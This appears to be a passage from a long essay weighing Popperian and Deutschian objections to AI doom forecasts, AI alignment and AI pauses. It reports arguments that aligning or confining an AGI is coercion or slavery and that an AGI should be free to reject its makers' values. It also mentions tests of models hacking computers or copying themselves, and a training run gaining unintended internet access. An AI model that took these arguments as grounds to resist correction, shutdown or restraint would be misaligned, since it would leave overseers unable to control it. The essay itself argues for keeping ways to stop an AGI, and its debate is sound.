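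Forecasters have done worse on longer-range questions about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3 percent. The two groups had months to exchange arguments but hardly changed one another's minds. The superforecasters also gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it in July 2025. Popper would not have been surprised that people with excellent records on elections failed to foresee this. But they were wrong because AI improved faster than they expected, so their error is no reason to think that doom is far off.

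Forecasters keep changing their dates for AGI too. The AI Futures Project, for example, has revised its dates repeatedly since it published *AI 2027* in April 2025. A Bayesian will rightly say that people ought to change their forecasts when they get new evidence, but repeated revisions do suggest that nobody knows the date, as Popper would have expected. The revisions have little bearing on whether AGI would be dangerous when it came.

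### Ignorance and safety

In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander, a prominent rationalist, accused the economist Tyler Cowen of a "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to reason that because nobody can predict what AI will do, it will be fine. Alexander argued that if astronomers saw an alien starship approaching Earth, our ignorance about its crew would be no reason to relax. Popper's argument is no reason to relax about AI either, because if the growth of knowledge makes forecasts of doom worthless, it makes forecasts of survival worthless too.

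Deutsch seems to accept that a threat can deserve expensive preparation even if nobody can give it a probability. He told Walker that nobody can estimate the probability of an asteroid arriving from an unexpected direction, but that people should be working out now how to build a fleet of nuclear-powered spaceships to meet it. He could say that we understand how an asteroid would kill us and have no equally good explanation of how an AI would. That may be right, but it's an argument about AI, and he would have to defend it without appealing to the unpredictability of knowledge.

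Popperians don't always apply their rule against prophecy to good news. When Walker reminded Deutsch of a passage in *The Beginning of Infinity* about people achieving immortality within the next few lifetimes, Deutsch couldn't remember the wording, but he said that if he had promised it within a certain time, that was a prophecy and he shouldn't have written it. The post for effective altruists says the growth of knowledge is impossible to forecast, then predicts that AI will not cause long-term unemployment and that the future will probably be richer, healthier and safer. In his 2020 essay, Chipkin wrote that virtually all measures of prosperity were improving. That was a fair description of recent decades, but Popper's warning that trends can stop applies to good trends too.

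## Should an AGI be aligned, and should AI be paused?

Deutsch objects to aligning an AGI for much the same reason he objects to making children obey. He thinks an AGI would be a person, so fixing its goals or forcing it to follow orders would be coercion. In *Creative Blocks*, a 2012 essay for Aeon, he argued that programming an AGI that is already running is a kind of education and also a moral debate, so treating it like ordinary software would be brainwashing and slavery. In DYEL's summary, he thinks enslaving such minds would be "both wrong and dangerous".

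Chipkin comes closest to discussing alignment or a pause in his fundraising appeal for Conjecture Institute. There he blames a wrong theory of knowledge for "blind alleys and errors" in both raising children and creating AI, but he doesn't say what anyone should do with an AGI. Deutsch and some of his other followers make the argument against alignment.

### Alignment as coercion

Part of the argument is the ordinary moral case against slavery, which you don't have to be a Popperian to accept. Peter Mawhorter, of Wellesley College, doubts that AGI is close, but argues that anyone who promises an economy of plenty based on AGI labor is advocating slavery without realizing it.

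The other part of the argument is that when one person forces another to give way, nobody finds out whether the losing idea was better. An AGI that couldn't question its makers' values would preserve their mistakes along with what they got right. If engineers had built such an AGI in 1800, it would probably still think that women shouldn't vote.

The critical rationalist Elliot Temple adds the technical objection that you can't reliably limit what a universal mind thinks without destroying nearly everything that makes it useful. That seems too strong. Most parents couldn't bring themselves to kill their children for money, and this doesn't make them worse at physics. A mind can apparently have some very firm values and still be creative about everything else.

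Some people who worry about AI also distrust the wish to control it. In a 2024 interview, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith talked about gentleness towards artificial minds and how to avoid ending up like Stalin in our urge to control the future. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do terrible damage if Vladimir Putin gave the orders. But he worries mainly about how much power such a system would have, whoever controlled it, so setting it free wouldn't reassure him.

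Deutsch's argument doesn't apply to today's language models, because he doesn't regard them as people. In 2025 Anthropic let some of its Claude models end abusive conversations, in case the models' welfare matters. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argued in an essay the same year that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious, because people would start campaigning for its rights.

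### Bringing up a child without coercion

*The Sovereign Child* follows Taking Children Seriously, a philosophy that Deutsch and the writer Sarah Fitz-Claridge developed in the 1990s. It starts from the idea that parents make mistakes too. A father who wins an argument about bedtime because he is bigger hasn't learned whether he was right. Parents and children should instead keep looking for a solution that they all prefer to what they first wanted.

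Stupple has five children, and he sets no limits on what they eat, when they go to bed or how long they spend on screens. He thinks a rule about sweets, for instance, teaches a child about the rule and the person enforcing it instead of about food. If a girl refuses to brush her teeth, parents following his approach might try another toothpaste, find out whether the brush hurts, or show her what a cavity looks like, but they wouldn't hold her down.

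Psychologists have generally found that children do better on average with warm parents who set firm limits than with warm parents who set few. This research doesn't refute Stupple, because most of it is correlational and few of the permissive parents studied put as much effort into explanation as he does. But it also doesn't support the idea that limits in themselves stunt children's minds.

For an AGI, a similar upbringing would mean answering its questions, arguing with it and letting it refuse. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, the post by a former believer in AI doom, adds property rights and freedom from confinement. It argues that confining an AGI is the most reliable way to create conflict with it, because every historical attempt to dominate thinking beings ended in rebellion or collapse. That history is wrong, since slavery lasted for thousands of years and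 slave-owners crushed most of the revolts. This refutes the prediction that oppression always fails, but the moral argument still holds because slavery was evil even where it was stable.

### Would it be wrong to raise children to share our values?

In the comments on *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, an anonymous reader quoted Temple's charge of slavery. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2022) objected that if giving an AGI our values makes it a slave, then parents who succeed in passing on their values have enslaved their children.

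The reader replied that the wrong is denying freedom of thought to any general intelligence, child or machine, and that an aligned AGI would have goals its owner chose instead of its own. Häggström didn't think "its own" added anything. He said our goals come from our genes, upbringing and education, yet we feel free because we do what we want, and an AGI would probably be just as content.

Contentment isn't a very good test, because an engineer could presumably build a mind that was content with anything. Douglas Adams imagined a cow that wants people to eat it, but that desire doesn't settle whether it was right to breed the cow. Häggström's argument about where goals come from is stronger. Nobody chooses their first values, so coming from outside can't be what makes a goal coercive.

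Followers of Taking Children Seriously can accept much of his comparison, because they oppose molding children to fit their parents' wishes. But they allow a parent to persuade a child, for example by giving reasons to be honest, as long as the child remains free to find them unconvincing. By that standard, aligning an AGI is coercive only if its makers prevent it from ever rejecting the values they gave it. Many alignment researchers would like to prevent that, because an AGI that can reject kindness might reject it.

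### Somebody has to choose where it starts

Evolution, not parental design, gives babies hunger, fear and an interest in faces, and many children try to comfort other people before they are two. An AGI would have none of this unless someone built it in or it emerged from training. If its makers decline to choose its first dispositions, it will still get some by accident.

Deutsch can reply that a universal explainer can criticise whatever it starts with, just as people override inborn drives. He could even accept designers making the AGI kind at first, provided it could reconsider later. This is a sensible answer, but in giving it he would concede that some alignment isn't coercion. He would also be assuming that the AGI will correct a bad starting point before doing much harm.

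Parents have years to notice problems in a child's upbringing, while the child is still too small to do much damage. An AGI that thought 100 times as fast as a person would get through 18 years of thought in about 66 days. If its teacher took a minute to answer a question, the wait would feel like an hour and forty minutes to the AGI. It might well learn from people anyway, but they would have very little time to notice such problems.

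Calling an AGI a person doesn't rule out every precaution either. New York quarantined the cook Mary Mallon, a healthy carrier of typhoid, for more than 25 years in total, although no court had convicted her of a crime. Many people think the city treated her unfairly, but few think health authorities should never isolate anyone. A humane society could similarly restrict an AGI's access to weapons laboratories while letting it think and say whatever it liked.

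Popper's politics support something like this. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that instead of asking who should rule, we should ask how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers can't do too much damage. For an AGI, that suggests keeping some way to stop it if it goes wrong, and giving it a way to challenge the people who can stop it. Deutsch is right that requiring permanent obedience would be a bad way to treat a person, but that doesn't mean an AGI's makers should give up every means of restraining it from the start.

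### The cost of slowing down

*Lords of the Cosmos* makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on whether machines can be people. Khemani and Chipkin argue that problems come from a lack of knowledge, and that progress therefore needs speed, creativity and freedom. They define wealth as all the transformations we know how to cause, so slowing the growth of knowledge also makes people poorer. They call environmentalism and relativism "Enemies of Civilization" because they think both slow the growth of knowledge and could turn a society that makes progress back into a static one.

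Their example is nuclear power. People have known how to build reactors for decades, but Khemani and Chipkin believe environmentalists halted their development, and that nobody can calculate how much suffering the missing power plants would have relieved. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha have tried to estimate a small part of it. By their estimate, Germany's decision to close reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident caused roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly through air pollution from the fossil fuel plants that replaced them. High construction costs have also held nuclear power back, so environmentalists don't deserve all the blame. Still, the example shows that refusing a technology can cause deaths that hardly anyone notices.

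The same reasoning counts against pausing AI research, at least if AI helps people solve problems. Chipkin doesn't draw that conclusion in his 2024 and 2025 newsletter posts or in the fundraising letter, and he takes no position there on any particular pause or AI law.

Other opponents of a pause criticize the precautionary principle, the rule that a possibly catastrophic technology should be held back until someone shows that it is safe. *On Pausing AI* (2023) endorses an editorial in which Bloomberg's editors called such a demand "a formula for outright stagnation", because no one can be fully confident that a technology will have only positive effects. The editors saw little harm in a short, partial moratorium, but expected it to grow into a broader opposition to progress. The standard in the open letter they were responding to was confidence that the effects would be positive and the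 risks manageable, which is much weaker than requiring no bad effects at all.

A deeper problem with the principle, which Deutsch raises in *The Beginning of Infinity*, is that nobody has shown that doing without a new technology is safe. Many past societies died out because they didn't know how to deal with a drought or a disease, and more caution about new ideas wouldn't have helped them.

### Mistakes that nobody survives

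The process of trial and error that Popper described works only if someone is left to learn from the error. Engineers were able to redesign reactors after Chernobyl because the accident left almost everyone alive. An AI that killed everyone would end that process.

Nielsen asks whether science will ever discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. He mentions researchers who accidentally made mousepox, a relative of smallpox, far more lethal, and later work that made it deadly even to vaccinated mice. Some recipes might have no defence. If anyone could easily make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, the only protection would be to avoid the research that led to it. Nielsen considers that example implausible, but he takes more seriously the possibility of self-replicating machines that are easy to make and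 hard to stop.

Khemani and Chipkin may be right that every problem is due to lack of knowledge, but it matters which knowledge we gain first. Nielsen observes that a missile shield is much more useful if you have it before your enemies have missiles. Someone who accepts the argument of *Lords of the Cosmos* could therefore want to speed up research into defences and delay research into weapons. In that case, a policy of faster progress would have to specify which research to speed up.

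Deutsch answers that civilisation's enemies don't observe moratoriums. If careful people stop, reckless ones catch up, so the best protection is for open societies to keep learning faster than anyone who wants to destroy them. That has worked so far against most human enemies, but it works less well if the research itself is the danger, because the careful people might then cause the disaster.

Popperians can fairly ask for an explanation of how the disaster would happen. Nielsen admits that his belief in recipes for ruin rests partly on intuition, and suspects that physicists share this intuition more often than economists because they have a better feel for what is hidden in nature. He also says that finding any route to ruin we can describe in detail doesn't take a superhuman mind. That may be true, but it makes the most worrying version of his claim very hard to criticise.

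Some simple arithmetic shows how much turns on this. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose an AGI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that delaying it for a year costs six million lives. If we count only the eight billion people alive now, the delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

$$\frac{6 \text{ million}}{8 \text{ billion}} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}300}$$

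Popperians won't accept a probability of extinction, and by the same standards they can't rely on the six million, which is a guess about what an AGI will discover. They can only compare explanations of how AI might save people with explanations of how it might kill them, and the second kind doesn't have to be certain to justify some delay.

### What kind of pause?

Supporters of a pause want quite different things. *We're Not Ready*, by Holden Karnofsky, argued in 2023 that the world wouldn't have adequate protection if AI transformed society within a few years. Given the choice, he would have paused AI development everywhere at once, but he was less sure about a pause that covered only some developers. The campaign group PauseAI, in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, concedes that stopping too early would deprive people of some of AI's benefits. It would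 still stop now, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice to act as if an uncertain deadline will fall on the earliest possible date. That advice is good when preparing early sacrifices little, but the two sides disagree about how much it would sacrifice.

Others would accept a regulator. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's 2023 survey of the debate, describes David Manheim's proposal for an agency like the one that approves American medicines. The agency would readily approve small systems and test the most advanced ones, for example by asking them to hack computers or spread copies of themselves. Development might pause only until the agency was ready. Supporters told libertarians that when regulation fails, it at least fails predictably, by stopping too much. Khemani and Chipkin could object that this is what regulation did to nuclear power.

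Critics have practical objections too. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* warns that large companies can shape the rules to keep out competitors, and that innovation will move to countries without such rules. The second point is a better argument against a national ban than against a worldwide one. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) prefers rules for particular uses to general rules for language models. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for a pause. Juan Londoño's *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (2026) objected that Sanders had mixed up separate problems and chosen the wrong solution.

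A pause can be temporary. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the next February, agreed on safety rules and let most of the work resume. Genetic engineering didn't stagnate afterwards.

A halt by a single company could be even shorter. If engineers discovered that a model in training had gained unintended access to the internet, they might stop the run, block the access and start again two weeks later.

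A Popperian would have little reason to object to that. The company would have found an error and corrected it, while researchers elsewhere remained free to work. A general ban would stop everyone, including people who might have found a better way to make AI safe, and governments might keep it long after the original reason no longer applied. But a company can halt only for a danger it notices, and it may be reluctant to stop for long while its competitors continue.
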